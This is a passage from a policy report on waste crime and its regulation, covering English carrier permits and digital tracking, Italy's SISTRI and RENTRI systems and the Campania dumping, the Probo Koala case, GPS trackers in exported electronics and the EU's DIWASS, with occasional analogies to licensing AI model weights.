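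For a large operation, it makes more sense to add up the saving across all loads. At 20 tonnes each, 30,000 tonnes is 1,500 loads, and at £2,500 a load the saving is £3.75 million. Even with a 50 per cent chance of conviction, the penalty would have to exceed £7.5 million to outweigh that saving. In Operation Lord, a recent Lincolnshire case that Molyneux mentioned, the company received an £80,000 fine and a confiscation order for about £40,000, which together equal the saving on about 48 loads. The case also led to prison sentences of up to 14 years in total, which are hard to include in the formula and may have frightened others more. Respondents to the Agency's survey considered prison the most effective deterrent.

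Larger fines would help only up to a point. Courts can already impose unlimited fines, but Molyneux said they don't fine people more than they can pay, and many defendants are individuals or small businesses. Willetts told the committee that the Agency doesn't always check what defendants say about their finances. If a court can realistically collect £25,000, the chance of punishment has to exceed 10 per cent to deter someone who would save £2,500 by breaking the law. Deterring small carriers therefore depends mostly on catching more of them.

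The other option is to reduce *s*. Molyneux thought the lasting solution was to give waste a value, so that its holders want to keep it. Closed-weight models already have such a value. Nobody pays a contractor to get rid of them, and a developer loses money if they leak, so the basic motive for dumping waste is absent. Taxes, by contrast, raise *s*. In 2025 the Treasury consulted on merging the two landfill tax rates, which would end the advantage of passing rubbish off as soil. Sam Corp of the Environmental Services Association, the industry's trade body, supported the aim but feared that some people would then dump the waste instead of taking it to landfill. Sigman's results on used oil suggest that his concern was justified.

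### The rule on permit fees

A Treasury rule on managing public money limited how the Agency could fund catching more offenders. Operators of permitted waste sites pay annual fees, but these fees pay for a service, so the Agency may spend them only on regulating permit holders. It has to pursue people without permits using a government grant, and the basic grant for waste crime had stayed at £10 million a year since April 2018.

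Willetts, who defends waste companies in court, said eight officers might visit a client's site on a Friday afternoon because they thought some wood was in the wrong place. If the client pointed out that someone down the road was burning tyres, the Agency would answer that it did not regulate the tyre burner, who had no permit. She has an obvious interest in lighter inspections, but other evidence supports her account. Scott understood that only 5.5 full-time investigators covered the area from Dorset to Dover.

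The rule is defensible because a company that pays for supervision of its own site can fairly object to paying for someone else's, and without a ring-fence an agency could treat fees as a general tax. But when the Agency proposed a 10 per cent levy on permit fees to fund work against waste crime, the companies' trade bodies supported it, although they wanted an evaluation of what it achieved. The levy would raise about £3.2 million.

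The Agency still prosecuted outsiders despite the rule. Of its 156 prosecutions, 94 were for illegal waste offences and 62 were for permit breaches. But 62 is a large number for a group of about 10,000 permits, more than nine in ten of which Molyneux rated as well run. Permit holders have known addresses and a file of conditions to check them against, so their offences are easier to find and prove, a bias the American inspections shared. Some sanctions, such as suspending a permit, also only work on permit holders. The trade site letsrecycle.com reported in *EA launched 30 criminal investigations under Operation Unite* (2026) that an 18-week campaign had also led to 17 suspended permits.

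The government has since added £5.6 million in 2025–26 and promised a further £45 million over the next three years, which Creagh said would take spending on waste crime above £30 million a year. An evaluation the Agency published in 2017 estimated that each pound it spent on tackling waste crime produced about £5 in tax, legitimate business and avoided harm. If that is roughly right, the extra investigators may do more good than the new paperwork.

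### Permits instead of registration

In July 2026 the House of Lords debated regulations that will replace the register with permits, starting in 2027. The transcript is in Westminster Brief's *Environmental Permitting (Waste Controlling or Transporting) and Relevant Functions of Primary Authorities* (2026). Applicants will have to pass checks, including criminal record checks, and show that they are technically competent. A permit will last three years and will cover transporting waste, controlling it (as brokers and dealers do) or both. The Agency will be able to suspend or revoke permits, and offenders will face up to five years in prison. Carriers will have to include their permit number in advertisements, such as those on Facebook or the side of a van, so that customers can look it up.

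This should stop people from registering dogs and goldfish as carriers. It should also keep out some criminals, but a criminal record check finds only people with convictions. There are about 50 waste prosecutions a year, so most dumpers probably have no conviction for dumping, and one who does could ask a relative to apply. The power to suspend a permit seems more useful because it threatens a carrier's living, and the Agency can use it for a breach of conditions without waiting years for a trial. In the formula, suspension raises both the chance and the severity of punishment, at least for carriers who hold a permit and want to keep it.

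A carrier who never applies for a licence loses nothing. The minister told peers that the new fees would fund compliance work, but if the fees are still ring-fenced, that work will consist of supervising the carriers who did apply. A licence for holders of powerful model weights would have the same problem. Large developers with lawyers and a head office would be the easiest to license, and the fees might pay for watching them most closely.

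### Tracking that starts at the gate

The second reform is a national database of waste movements. Sites in England that receive waste have had to use it since 1 October 2026, including farm composting and anaerobic digestion plants that take in other people's waste, according to FarmingUK's *Farm AD and composting sites face new digital waste rules from today* (2026). The UK scheme was originally due in April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *On the Horizon* (2026), and Italy had tried electronic tracking years earlier.

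Northern Ireland joins digital waste tracking in January 2027, at the same time as Scotland. The current government guidance, *Report receipt of waste*, gives this date, as do NetRegs and Clyde & Co. Some official pages give earlier dates. The policy paper and the Environment Agency's *Digital Waste Tracking goes live* (2026), both from April 2026, give October 2026. *Digital Waste Tracking*, an outdated page from the Northern Irish environment department, DAERA, still gives April 2026.

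Under *The Digital Waste Tracking (England) Regulations 2026*, a permitted site must record each load by the end of the second working day after it arrives. The site gives the time of arrival, the vehicle's registration number, and a description, code and weight for the waste. It must name the carrier and either give the carrier's registration number or explain why there isn't one. It does not have to record the producer or where the waste came from. For a hazardous load, the site also enters the consignment note code, which an inspector could use to find the producer, but an ordinary load has no such link. Sites may estimate weights, and judging by e-Manifest, the entries will probably contain more than a few mistakes. The fixed penalty for failing to comply is £1,000, although the Agency can set higher penalties or prosecute.

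The government argues that regulators will at last have timely data. An officer who stops an empty lorry can check whether its last load reached a legitimate site. The Agency can spot a site that accepts more waste than its permit allows, or types of waste the permit doesn't cover. Ministers expect savings of nearly £600 million over 15 years, against software costs of under £39 million and transition costs of about £1.5 million. Part of the savings comes from abolishing quarterly returns, and that part seems fairly secure once the old reporting ends. The rest depends on waste crime falling and legitimate companies getting the business.

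Defra also had a sensible reason for starting with receiving sites. It knows how many there are and who runs them, whereas many registered carriers may no longer be working. But for the first year, the database therefore covers only waste that arrives at a legal site. If a builder pays a carrier to remove a load of plasterboard and the carrier tips it in a wood, no site records the load. The builder doesn't record it either, so there is no incomplete entry to make an official suspicious. Even the flawed American system would leave the producer with an unmatched copy of a manifest if the waste were hazardous.

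Circular Online's *Mandatory Digital Waste Tracking rollout delayed by six months* reports that carriers are due to start using the digital waste tracking system in October 2027, six months later than the government had planned. If carriers record each load when they collect it, officials can compare collections with arrivals. A dishonest carrier can still leave a load out, so the comparison will be much more reliable if the waste producer makes the first entry, or at least checks that the carrier has made one.

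Until the second phase, waste could move to places with less oversight. About 150,000 exemption holders, who may handle waste in supposedly low-risk ways without a permit, also remain outside the database. The Lords committee noted that operators often register several exemptions at one site, and that Defra finds this common where it discovers illegal activity. The government plans to abolish three exemptions and tighten seven. One reader of the Environment Agency's announcement warned that criminals would divert waste to exempt sites in the meantime. A sole trader commented on the same announcement that his local recycling centre had suspended its small-business permits and sent him to the weighbridge, where half a ton of garden waste would cost £83, though he had never paid more than about £15. The regulations allow estimated weights, so the centre seems to have gone further than it needed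 to. This is only one complaint, but it shows how a tracking rule can raise the price of legal disposal and so increase the incentive to dump waste illegally.

The Lords committee welcomed both reforms and asked the government to hurry, but warned that they "will not prevent parallel, unregulated systems from emerging" unless an effective and well-funded regulator enforces them. When Creagh explained the £26 annual fee to MPs, she acknowledged that "lots of people are not on the system" and that the government did not know where they were.

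The database already seems to be affecting carriers as well as the sites that have to use it. In November 2026, letsrecycle.com's *Waste carrier licence applications more than double after DWT launch* reported that applications in England had more than doubled since the first phase began. This is probably because receiving sites now have to ask for a registration number, and many carriers who used those sites didn't have one. These carriers were delivering waste to legal sites, so they were probably not the worst offenders. For now, they are joining the old register, which still has no background checks.

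## Italy's electronic waste tracking system and the dumping in Campania

Italy had already tried a more ambitious system than England's database. In 2010 it set out to follow business waste from producer to receiving site, using satellite trackers on the lorries and a central computer to collect the data. The main aim was to stop organised crime from dumping waste. Campania, the region around Naples, had become notorious for this dumping.

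### Dumping and burning in Campania

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), which draws on more than twenty years of parliamentary inquiries, dates the dumping to at least 1988. An informer from one of the criminal groups said that highway construction near Caserta that year left the groups about 240 hectares of excavated land to fill with hazardous waste.

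The waste included household rubbish from towns with full landfills and industrial waste from northern Italy and abroad. Traffickers buried it in quarries and in pits on farmland, sometimes deep enough to reach groundwater, and farmers kept using the land above it. They also mixed hazardous waste into compost. One set of investigations that began in 1999 uncovered about a million tonnes of trafficked waste, including paint residue and industrial sludge. A parliamentary commission observed in 2004 that the trade paid criminals well and cut costs for certain industries.

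So much waste burned in the open that the area became known as the Terra dei Fuochi, the Land of Fires. The official list covers ninety municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. Many of the people responsible had nothing to do with organised crime. The official who coordinated the response told a commission in 2015 that local textile and leather workshops often made counterfeit goods. Because this production was illegal, they could not dispose of their waste legally, so they burned it or disposed of it illegally in other ways. Unauthorised building sites also dumped and burned waste, and some residents left rubbish in remote places to avoid sorting it.

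Other frauds depended on working waste plants and official paperwork. In the 1990s, hazardous waste from the north went to storage sites in Caserta province, where operators relabelled it as non-hazardous and sent it on to illegal landfills. The Italian government told the Court that, in a later Naples case, owners of recovery plants had illegally disposed of about 1.07 million tonnes of waste by changing the waste codes. A court sentenced nine people in 2013, but six years later their appeal still had no hearing date. Every lorry in such a fraud can have a complete set of documents. A developer could defeat a register of models in much the same way by uploading a fine-tune under a false description of its base model.

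### What the Court found and ordered

On 30 January 2025 the Court held unanimously that Italy had violated the right to life of people living in the area. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s. The informer described it to a parliamentary commission in October 1997, but his evidence remained a state secret until October 2013. Italy's first general law on the problem followed that December. The Court called Italy's delay "unacceptable". In 2011, health staff of the US Navy, which has personnel around Naples, had already recommended that future residents live above the ground floor and that those living off base keep using bottled water.

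The government argued that nobody had proved a link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness. Several studies had found more cancer deaths in the affected areas, though one noted that infections and smoking might have contributed. The Court did not require individual proof, reasoning that a state that has failed to investigate a known danger should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty. But it rejected complaints from people who lived outside the ninety officially listed municipalities, even though a Senate committee had acknowledged that the list rested on presumptions.

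Until 2001 the law also treated environmental crimes as minor offences, with light penalties and short time limits for prosecution. The government cited seven sets of criminal proceedings as proof of its efforts. The Court accepted four of them as evidence of effective prosecution, which it considered far too few.

The court ordered Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, with deadlines and a clear division of responsibilities between authorities. Italy must also set up an independent body to monitor progress, including members with no ties to the state, and a single public website with information on the pollution and the clean-up. It has two years from the date the judgment becomes final, so the deadline falls in 2027 at the earliest. Officials knew about the dumping for three decades and did little, so independent monitoring of the authorities seems a sensible priority, and a waste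 register would not have provided it.

### SISTRI, from launch to abolition

An environment ministry decree of 17 December 2009 created the tracking system, called SISTRI, long before the judgment. At a 2012 hearing in the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, a speaker quoted the earlier amendment behind the system, which linked waste tracking to national security and the fight against organised crime. The speaker said the environmental police had strongly wanted the system as an investigative tool. VareseNews (2010) reported that more than 700,000 businesses and tradespeople would have to use it.

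Each company received a USB key to identify itself and enter its waste records. Lorries got a black box, which the environment ministry (Ministero dell'Ambiente) owned and lent to the carrier. According to the ministry's report to parliament, *Relazione sul funzionamento del sistema di controllo della tracciabilità dei rifiuti (SISTRI)* (2017), the lorry kit included a satellite antenna to find the vehicle's position, a mobile antenna to send the data and a panic button. Treatment plants had surveillance cameras. The Carabinieri, one of Italy's national police forces, ran the system, and Selex Service Management, part of the defence group Finmeccanica, supplied it.

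SISTRI was due to start on 1 October 2010, but the government repeatedly postponed it for technical and administrative reasons, according to the legal publisher Edizioni Simone. In September 2011 an environment ministry witness told Italy's Chamber of Deputies that the system perhaps should have been introduced gradually, since many small hauliers had never used a computer for this kind of work. The witness also suspected that some of the resistance had other motives. The government later suspended the system. Corrado Passera, then minister for economic development, still insisted that Italy could not abandon it, because the country needed a way to fight the "ecomafia" (Trasporti-Italia's *Sistri*).

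By 2017 companies had to keep both electronic and paper records. The government had suspended most penalties for breaking SISTRI's rules, but it could still fine a company for failing to enrol or pay the annual contribution. A company therefore had to pay for the system but risked no SISTRI penalty if it entered no data. VareseNews' *Orsi* (2015) had already reported complaints that the government was demanding contributions for a system it said it wanted to scrap.

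The government abolished SISTRI from 1 January 2019. The environment minister, Sergio Costa, said it had never really operated and had cost more than €141 million since 2010 (La Rassegna, *Sistri ufficialmente abolito dal 1° gennaio 2019*, 2018). Companies' contributions were meant to fund it, but the state also had to pay Selex, including a €10 million advance for 2017. Carriers generally had to pay for any black box they lost or broke. After the abolition, businesses returned to the paper forms, registers and annual declarations, which most had never been able to give up.

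### The contract and the investigations

Selex won the contract without a competitive tender, and military secrecy covered its contents, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano. Naples prosecutors investigated the company's former chief executive, suspecting that the secrecy had helped people drain public money through the project. *Relazione sul Sistri*, a parliamentary commission's report (Bratti and Russo, 2013), also covers Naples investigations into the system's effectiveness, its invoices and suspected financial offences.

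The former chief executive told parliament in June 2012 that each USB key took about an hour to prepare, at €25 plus overheads. When asked whether Selex had looked for a cheaper or faster supplier, he said it had used its subcontractor because that firm was available (Camera dei deputati). Even if no crime was committed, secrecy and the lack of a tender made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the price was reasonable.

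The state also had difficulty changing supplier. It held a tender for a replacement, but a losing bidder challenged the award in court. The purchasing agency cancelled the award, reassessed the bids and chose the same winner, and the loser then sued again. In mid-2017 the ministry was still waiting for the court and had not signed a contract, so Selex kept running the old system.

### What better engineering could have fixed

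Some of the faults were ordinary technical ones. Companies complained to Passera that SISTRI did not work with their own software. A hauliers' association in Sardinia said that tests had found defects in the USB keys and black boxes, though its members had an interest in avoiding the cost. Foreign carriers had trouble enrolling because the system required an Italian tax code, which they lacked. The ministry eventually let them enter a foreign VAT number, and the European Commission closed its inquiry into this in June 2017. A national register of model weights would need to avoid requiring a domestic identifier, since many important models come from abroad.

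The hardware also created administrative work. Only authorised workshops could remove a black box, so the ministry had to write procedures for boxes that carriers had lost, scrapped with the lorry or sold to the next owner. It also authorised the removal of SISTRI cameras from closed waste plants case by case.

A larger mistake was to put so much of the cost on companies that already followed the law. A small business with a few drums of waste a year had to use much of the same technology as a large waste company, and it saved no time on forms because the paper records were still required. The government could have started with carriers and treatment plants, which are fewer and handle far more waste each, and added small producers once the system worked. The burden may even have encouraged dumping by making legal disposal more expensive.

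Better technology would not have helped with people who stayed outside the system. A workshop making counterfeit handbags would not have ordered a USB key. Residents in the Strasbourg case submitted a press article about arsonists who put false number plates on their vehicles, and such people would have been unlikely to carry a government tracker. A black box also cannot detect what a lorry is carrying, so if a plant relabels hazardous waste as harmless, the box records the journey under the false description.

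SISTRI might have caught an enrolled carrier who signed for a load and then dumped it on the way, since the lorry's route would show the detour. The American forgers had exploited the lack of such a check, so the idea had some merit. Illegal waste fires handled by firefighters in the provinces of Naples and Caserta fell from 3,984 in 2012 to 1,442 in 2017, but SISTRI barely functioned in that period, so patrols and better coordination are more plausible causes. These figures do not cover buried waste.

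A more promising use for the black boxes came up in L'Aquila after the 2009 earthquake. Contractors there had to register and report the rubble they removed. If they didn't, the owners' rebuilding grants could be cut and the contractors could lose their permission to transport rubble. In June 2017 the ministry sent the reconstruction offices an agreement under which SISTRI would track the lorries. In L'Aquila, contractors needed to enrol to get paid work. A register of model holders might likewise attract more of the right people if it offered them something they wanted, such as access to a developer's newest weights.

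### RENTRI

The law that abolished SISTRI also created its successor, RENTRI, but Italy did not issue the detailed rules until April 2023 or open enrolment until 15 December 2024. It therefore tracked waste only on paper for almost six years.

RENTRI is mostly a website and database. The ministry runs it directly with help from the national register of waste operators, according to the Camera di Commercio del Molise, a local chamber of commerce. Companies no longer need a USB key. The new rules keep satellite tracking for vehicles that carry hazardous waste, according to ANCE's *RENTRI* (2026), a briefing from the builders' association. Companies' fees are again supposed to cover the running costs.

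This time the government enrolled companies in stages. Carriers, waste operators and producers with more than 50 employees had until 14 April 2025 to enrol, medium-sized producers had until 14 August 2025, and hazardous waste producers with ten employees or fewer had until 13 February 2026. Producers that do not have to enrol can still use paper forms, but they must register online to issue each one (Camera di Commercio della Maremma e del Tirreno). Even a small producer's form is therefore issued through an official system before the lorry leaves, which England's database does not yet require.

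Italy has continued to postpone deadlines. Enrolled companies were supposed to switch to digital transport forms in February 2026, but parliament let them choose paper until 15 September. The producer's choice applied to everyone who handled the load, so at least they did not have to return to double records. Just before the new deadline, Zazoom's *RENTRI il 15 settembre termina il periodo transitorio per il FIR cartaceo* (2026) still gave that date as the end of the paper option. In November Daniele Gizzi, who heads the register of waste operators, said that paper was obsolete and that Italy now managed its waste digitally (Modica (2026), in *Gizzi*). But his organisation helps to run RENTRI, and he was speaking less than two months after the change. It is too early to know how well companies are complying.

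RENTRI remains vulnerable to the kind of relabelling fraud seen in Campania. According to the Camera di Commercio di Ferrara's *RENTRI*, enrolled companies must use digital forms for all their waste, but they have to send the ministry data only from the forms for hazardous waste. The satellite tracking rule also covers only hazardous loads. Someone who changes a hazardous waste code to a non-hazardous one can therefore avoid both checks on the next journey, though other records may still reveal a mismatch. Rules that apply only to AI models above a capability threshold would create a similar temptation to understate what a model can do.

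In July 2026 the ministry opened RENTRI's aggregated data to the public (Salemi, 2026, *Scopri la piattaforma Mase per la tracciabilità online dei rifiuti*). The data cover hazardous and non-hazardous waste declared by enrolled companies. They do not meet the Court's demand for public information, because people in the Terra dei Fuochi need to know about undeclared waste and whether anyone has cleaned it up.

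## Waste shipped across borders: the Probo Koala and hidden trackers in electronic waste

In the American, English and Italian systems, one country's authorities can in principle inspect both the factory and the receiving site, but no single regulator can do so once waste crosses a border. The Basel Convention, which governments adopted in 1989 after companies dumped toxic waste in Africa, is meant to make up for this by having the governments along the route make arrangements with each other before the waste moves.

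### How the Basel procedure works

Suppose a factory in Ghana wants to send spent solvent to an incinerator in France, by ship to Spain and then by lorry. According to the Basel Convention's *Notification and Movement Documents*, Ghana must notify the Spanish and French authorities in writing, or make the factory do so through the Ghanaian authority. The notification names the producer, the carriers and the disposal site, and describes the waste, the process that created it and the planned treatment.

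The solvent then has to wait, because a shipment may proceed only once all the states concerned have consented in writing, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment programme. This requirement, called prior informed consent, gives the importing country a veto, whereas under an export control on model weights the exporting government alone would decide.

When the solvent leaves, a movement document travels with it to the point of disposal, and everyone who takes charge of the load signs the document, as with an American manifest. The incinerator has to report to the factory and the Ghanaian authority twice, once when the solvent arrives and again after burning it. The second report confirms disposal, whereas a signed American manifest shows only that a load arrived. If the reports don't come, Ghana or the factory must alert France.

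A shipment is illegal if it is made without the required notice or consent, if it relies on consent obtained by fraud, if the load differs materially from its documents, or if it ends in deliberate dumping. When the exporter or producer is to blame, the exporting country must make sure that they take the waste back, or take it back itself, normally within 30 days of learning of the problem. When the importer or disposal site is to blame, the importing country must arrange proper disposal. Nobody can return model weights in this sense, since whoever sends back a file can keep a copy.

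Countries that have joined the Basel Convention may not trade the waste it covers with countries that haven't, unless they have a separate agreement. That agreement must be "no less environmentally sound" than the convention, according to WikiWaste's *UN Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary movements of Hazardous Wastes*. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and it trades waste with other rich countries under such an agreement. If an American company sends old monitors to a member country that has no such agreement with the United States, the importing country breaks its obligations by letting them in. The exporter may not have broken any American law, because no federal law bans the export of electronic waste, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Hidden GPS Trackers Catch E-Waste Recyclers Exporting Toxic Electronics*. The United States has no duty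 under the convention to take the monitors back, so stopping them is mostly up to customs officers at the port of arrival.

### The waste aboard the Probo Koala

The best-known failure of these rules began in late 2005, when Mexico's state oil company was selling coker naphtha, a dirty, unrefined petrol, very cheaply because it could not refine it. The oil trader Trafigura decided to buy it, clean it and blend it into fuel. Amnesty International and Greenpeace Netherlands' *The Toxic Truth* (2012) reproduces an internal email in which an employee predicted that each cargo "should make 7m!!" The two organisations wanted Britain to prosecute Trafigura, which criticised their findings, but much of the report relies on such emails and on Dutch court rulings.

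Trafigura cleaned the naphtha by mixing it with caustic soda, which draws out foul-smelling sulphur compounds and leaves a toxic liquid. A specialised plant can treat this liquid to make it less harmful, but Trafigura chose to skip that step. It knew disposal would be difficult. According to a December 2005 email, most countries had banned this kind of washing because of the waste.

Trafigura first had the petrol washed at terminals in the United Arab Emirates and Tunisia. Tunisia stopped the washing after gases leaked and workers had trouble breathing. Trafigura then moved the process to a ship it had chartered, the *Probo Koala*. A Dutch court found no record of anyone washing petrol this way at sea before. By the end of June 2006, the ship held more than 500 cubic metres of waste. Trafigura had asked at four places in southern Europe, but none could take it.

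### Amsterdam

Amsterdam Port Services (APS), which had Dutch authorisation to receive waste from ships, agreed to take the load. A Trafigura employee described it to APS by email as "Gasoline Slops", mostly water, petrol and caustic soda. The ship's agent notified the port of "oily tank washings". Trafigura says its employee also explained the waste's origin and composition by telephone. APS denied this, and a Dutch court did not find the employee's account credible.

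The description also affected which law applied. The Basel Convention doesn't cover waste from the normal operations of a ship, which falls under the marine pollution treaty MARPOL. Trafigura consistently called its waste "slops", a common word for the residue in a ship's tanks. If that was correct, nobody needed Basel consent to move it. The Dutch courts instead described the washing as an industrial process that Trafigura had moved from land to sea.

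APS began pumping the waste onto a barge on 2 July. The stench was so bad that APS tested a sample and found the waste far more contaminated than it had expected. It raised its price from €27 to €1,000 a cubic metre. Dutch police, who reconstructed the voyage, estimated that the tanks held about 544 cubic metres, so the bill for the whole load would have risen from about €15,000 to about €544,000. Even the higher bill was small compared with the profit that the employee had predicted from a single cargo. Trafigura refused to pay and asked for its waste back.

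The Dutch police had also taken samples. After much discussion, the authorities still let APS pump the waste back aboard on 5 July, without knowing where the ship would take it. Amnesty International and Greenpeace Netherlands argue that the Netherlands was the country best placed to prevent what followed. This seems right, because Amsterdam had an authorised facility, a test had shown that the waste was not what APS had agreed to treat, and the authorities knew enough to insist on a lawful destination before the ship left.

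### Abidjan

Estonian port officials inspected the *Probo Koala* a few days later and let it go. Several attempts to unload the waste in Nigeria failed. On 17 August Trafigura emailed its subsidiary in Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, to say that the ship would arrive soon and needed to unload. By then Dutch police had told Trafigura that the material on board was chemical waste and asked to see the discharge records.

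A local company, Compagnie Tommy, took the job. It had received its licence on 12 July, a week after the waste went back on board in Amsterdam. Under its handwritten contract with Trafigura, the waste would go to Akouédo, an open-air dump that could not treat it. The contract did not mention treatment. On 19 August hired lorries began taking the waste there. The dump closed because of the smell, and the drivers left the rest at about 18 places around the city.

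More than 100,000 people received medical treatment, and the authorities attributed 15 to 17 deaths to the waste. Trafigura denies any link between the waste and the casualties. By 2012 nobody had published a full account of the waste's contents or studied its longer-term effects on residents' health, so the extent of the harm is hard to establish.

On 22 August the Dutch authorities asked for a discharge report and an invoice. According to Amnesty International and Greenpeace Netherlands, Trafigura executives in London then asked Compagnie Tommy to change its invoice to show a much higher price. The obvious explanation is that the real price was too low to cover proper treatment. An exporter and a disposal site working together could falsify a confirmation of disposal under the Basel procedure in the same way.

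Trafigura could point to a port notification, a licensed contractor, a signed contract and an invoice. But the port notification used a description that came from Trafigura's side, and the licence did not mean that Compagnie Tommy could treat the waste. A Basel notification would have been harder to get around, because someone would have had to explain how the waste arose and name a disposal site before the ship left Amsterdam, when Compagnie Tommy did not yet have a licence. However, the exporter has to start that procedure, and it can avoid doing so by calling its waste slops.

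### Who paid for the dumping

Trafigura has maintained that the dumping and its aftermath were not its fault, and no court has heard the whole case. In February 2007 the company agreed to pay Côte d'Ivoire about $195 million, and the government gave up its right to prosecute or sue. Executives who had spent five months in an Abidjan prison left the country the next day. An Ivorian court eventually convicted two people: the head of Compagnie Tommy, who got 20 years, and a shipping agent, who got five.

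About 30,000 people sued Trafigura in Britain for personal injury. The company settled in 2009 for £30 million without admitting liability. About 6,000 claimants never received their share, because a group that falsely claimed to represent them gained control of part of the money.

Only the Netherlands convicted Trafigura. In December 2011 an appeal court upheld a €1 million fine for illegally exporting the waste and failing to disclose that it was harmful. Another Dutch court had decided that April that the company would not be prosecuted in the Netherlands for the dumping itself. The fine was less than twice what treatment in Amsterdam would have cost. The settlements were much larger, but they came after an international scandal, so a trader who expected to dump waste unnoticed might have worried only about the fine.

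### Trackers in old monitors

People noticed the *Probo Koala*'s waste by its stench, first in Amsterdam and then in Abidjan. A container of old computer monitors attracts no such attention, so the Basel Action Network (BAN), a campaign group in Seattle, hid GPS trackers in 205 old printers and monitors and delivered them to recyclers and Goodwill charity shops around the United States. BAN's director describes the project in *The View from BAN* (Puckett, 2016).

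Nearly a third of all the devices went to developing countries, according to The Intercept's *GPS Tracking Devices Catch Major U.S. Recyclers Exporting Toxic E-Waste* (2016). BAN's more widely quoted figure of 40 per cent, or about 61 devices, covers only the 152 that it gave to recyclers. Most of the exported devices ended up in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, and BAN considered the vast majority of the exports illegal, according to an article from the Center for Jobs.

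BAN tracked only printers and monitors, so these figures do not mean that the United States exports 40 per cent of its electronic waste. A recycler might process a valuable laptop at home while shipping a bulky old monitor abroad. A tracker also shows where a device went but not who sent it there, since the first recycler may have sold it to another. Robin Ingenthron of Good Point Recycling told Recycling Today that he understood BAN's focus on the problem, though he seems to have been less comfortable with the trackers. He has an interest here, because Puckett had named Good Point among the companies the project implicated.

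### Total Reclaim

BAN's best evidence concerned Total Reclaim, the largest electronics recycler in the American Northwest. Washington State paid it to recycle electronics under a programme that barred participants from sending hazardous devices overseas. The company had also promised not to export them, both in a public pledge and in contracts with customers such as the City of Seattle.

In 2014, some of BAN's trackers went from Total Reclaim to Hong Kong. BAN's staff followed them and found labourers smashing flat-screen monitors without protection from the mercury inside. Total Reclaim had been exporting monitors since 2008. By 2015 it had shipped at least 8.3 million pounds of them (about 3,800 tonnes), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners of Northwest’s Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison*.

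During those years the owners lied to customers and auditors, falsified documents and stored the monitors at an undisclosed site. They also told state agencies that they were recycling the screens properly, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners of Northwest’s Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Plead Guilty*. When BAN showed them its findings, they altered hundreds of shipping records.

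The state fined Total Reclaim $444,000 in 2016. The two owners pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and in April 2019 a judge sentenced each of them to 28 months in prison. They also agreed to pay $945,663 in restitution. Together, the fine and restitution came to little more than half of the roughly $2.6 million the company had saved by avoiding proper disposal. Leaving aside the prison terms and any lost customers, the fraud would have been profitable even if the owners had been certain of getting caught.

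### Why the trackers worked

BAN had missed Total Reclaim's fraud as a certifier and discovered it only when it tracked monitors. McDonald notes in an article for the American Ceramic Society that Total Reclaim was a long-time partner in e-Stewards, BAN's scheme for responsible recyclers. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Electronics recycler fined $444,000 for illegally disposing of dangerous waste overseas* (2016) describes BAN as a group that certifies recyclers for the state programme.

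An auditor mostly sees what a company shows them. If the company leaves a second warehouse off its list of sites and writes invoices to match, even a careful auditor may well find its records consistent. Comparing the records with each other doesn't help much when the same people wrote all of them. BAN's trackers sent their positions to BAN, so the company could not edit the data. The staff also didn't know which monitors contained trackers, so they could not treat those monitors differently.

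A tester doesn't need many devices to catch a company that cheats often. If a recycler exports a fraction *f* of its monitors and a tester plants *n* trackers at random, the chance that at least one goes abroad is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With ten trackers, the chance that at least one is exported is about 89 per cent if the recycler exports a fifth of its monitors, but only 40 per cent if it exports a twentieth. The formula assumes that every tracker works and that the recycler handles each monitor independently. The tester also has to choose the right kind of device. The exported flat screens were a small part of the electronics Washington collected, so trackers in a different product might have revealed no exports.

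Covert testing could also work on licensed holders of model weights. A tester could pose as a customer and ask a licensee for a copy it has no right to pass on. This would reveal less than a tracker, because a file of weights does not transmit its location and the tester would learn only about the licensees they approached.

The trade continued after Total Reclaim was caught. In October 2025 the Basel Action Network (BAN) reported on at least ten American companies that it said were exporting used electronics to Asia and the Middle East (Fortune (2025)). BAN's *Following the Smoke* (2025) used trade data and observation on the ground as well as GPS trackers, and estimated that the trade was worth a billion dollars. Many of the electronics were going to countries that had banned their import. The trackers gave prosecutors a strong case against one company, but other American exporters still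 faced no federal ban.

### The European Union's digital system

The European Union is trying to improve the documents themselves. Since 21 May 2026, companies have had to use its Digital Waste Shipment System (DIWASS) for every shipment that needs prior consent, which includes hazardous waste, mixed household rubbish and anything bound for disposal. Authorities can see the data immediately, according to the European Commission's *EU’s new Waste Shipment Regulation and DIWASS digital platform go live* (2026).

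Green-listed waste, which is non-hazardous waste on its way to recycling or other recovery, follows a simpler procedure. It needs no advance consent and travels with a form called Annex VII. In 2024, 50 million tonnes of it moved within the EU, compared with 26 million tonnes of waste shipped between member states with consent. The regulation requires companies to complete Annex VII in DIWASS too, but the technical documentation was delayed, so the Commission and member states agreed to a transition period until the end of 2026.

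The German Federal Environment Ministry's *Latest information from the Federal Environment Ministry (BMUKN) and the federal states* (2026) explains that the regulation allows no exemptions, so German authorities could not permit paper forms and instead promised not to punish anyone for using them. Companies also did not have to send copies to the authorities, so a false description on a paper form could go unnoticed unless an inspector stopped the lorry or visited the company.

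On 25 November 2026, participants in an expert meeting with the Commission agreed to move the deadline to 1 September 2027 without changing the regulation. Szombathy (2026) reports this in *Zwei-Tage-Frist bei Grüne-Liste-Verbringungen*, citing a recycling association that still objects to another rule, which requires companies to complete Annex VII, even on paper, at least two working days before a shipment starts so that authorities have time to check for false information. Companies may add the quantity, carrier and container number later, but the association says that buyers, receiving sites and dates also change at short notice. The rule makes good sense for digital forms, but it achieves much less while a paper form can stay in a company's office until the lorry leaves.

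The industry had practical reasons to want more time. Szombathy (2026) reports in *Altpapiermarkt* that an electronic notification can fail if one company in the chain has not registered properly, and that some authorities have a backlog of registrations. BIR (2026), the recycling industry's international federation, said that only tens of the more than 1,000 paper plants in Asia had registered, and warned of a "catastrophe" for European exports of waste paper. BIR was campaigning for a delay, so it had reason to overstate the problem, but the EU can't easily force a paper mill in India to register.

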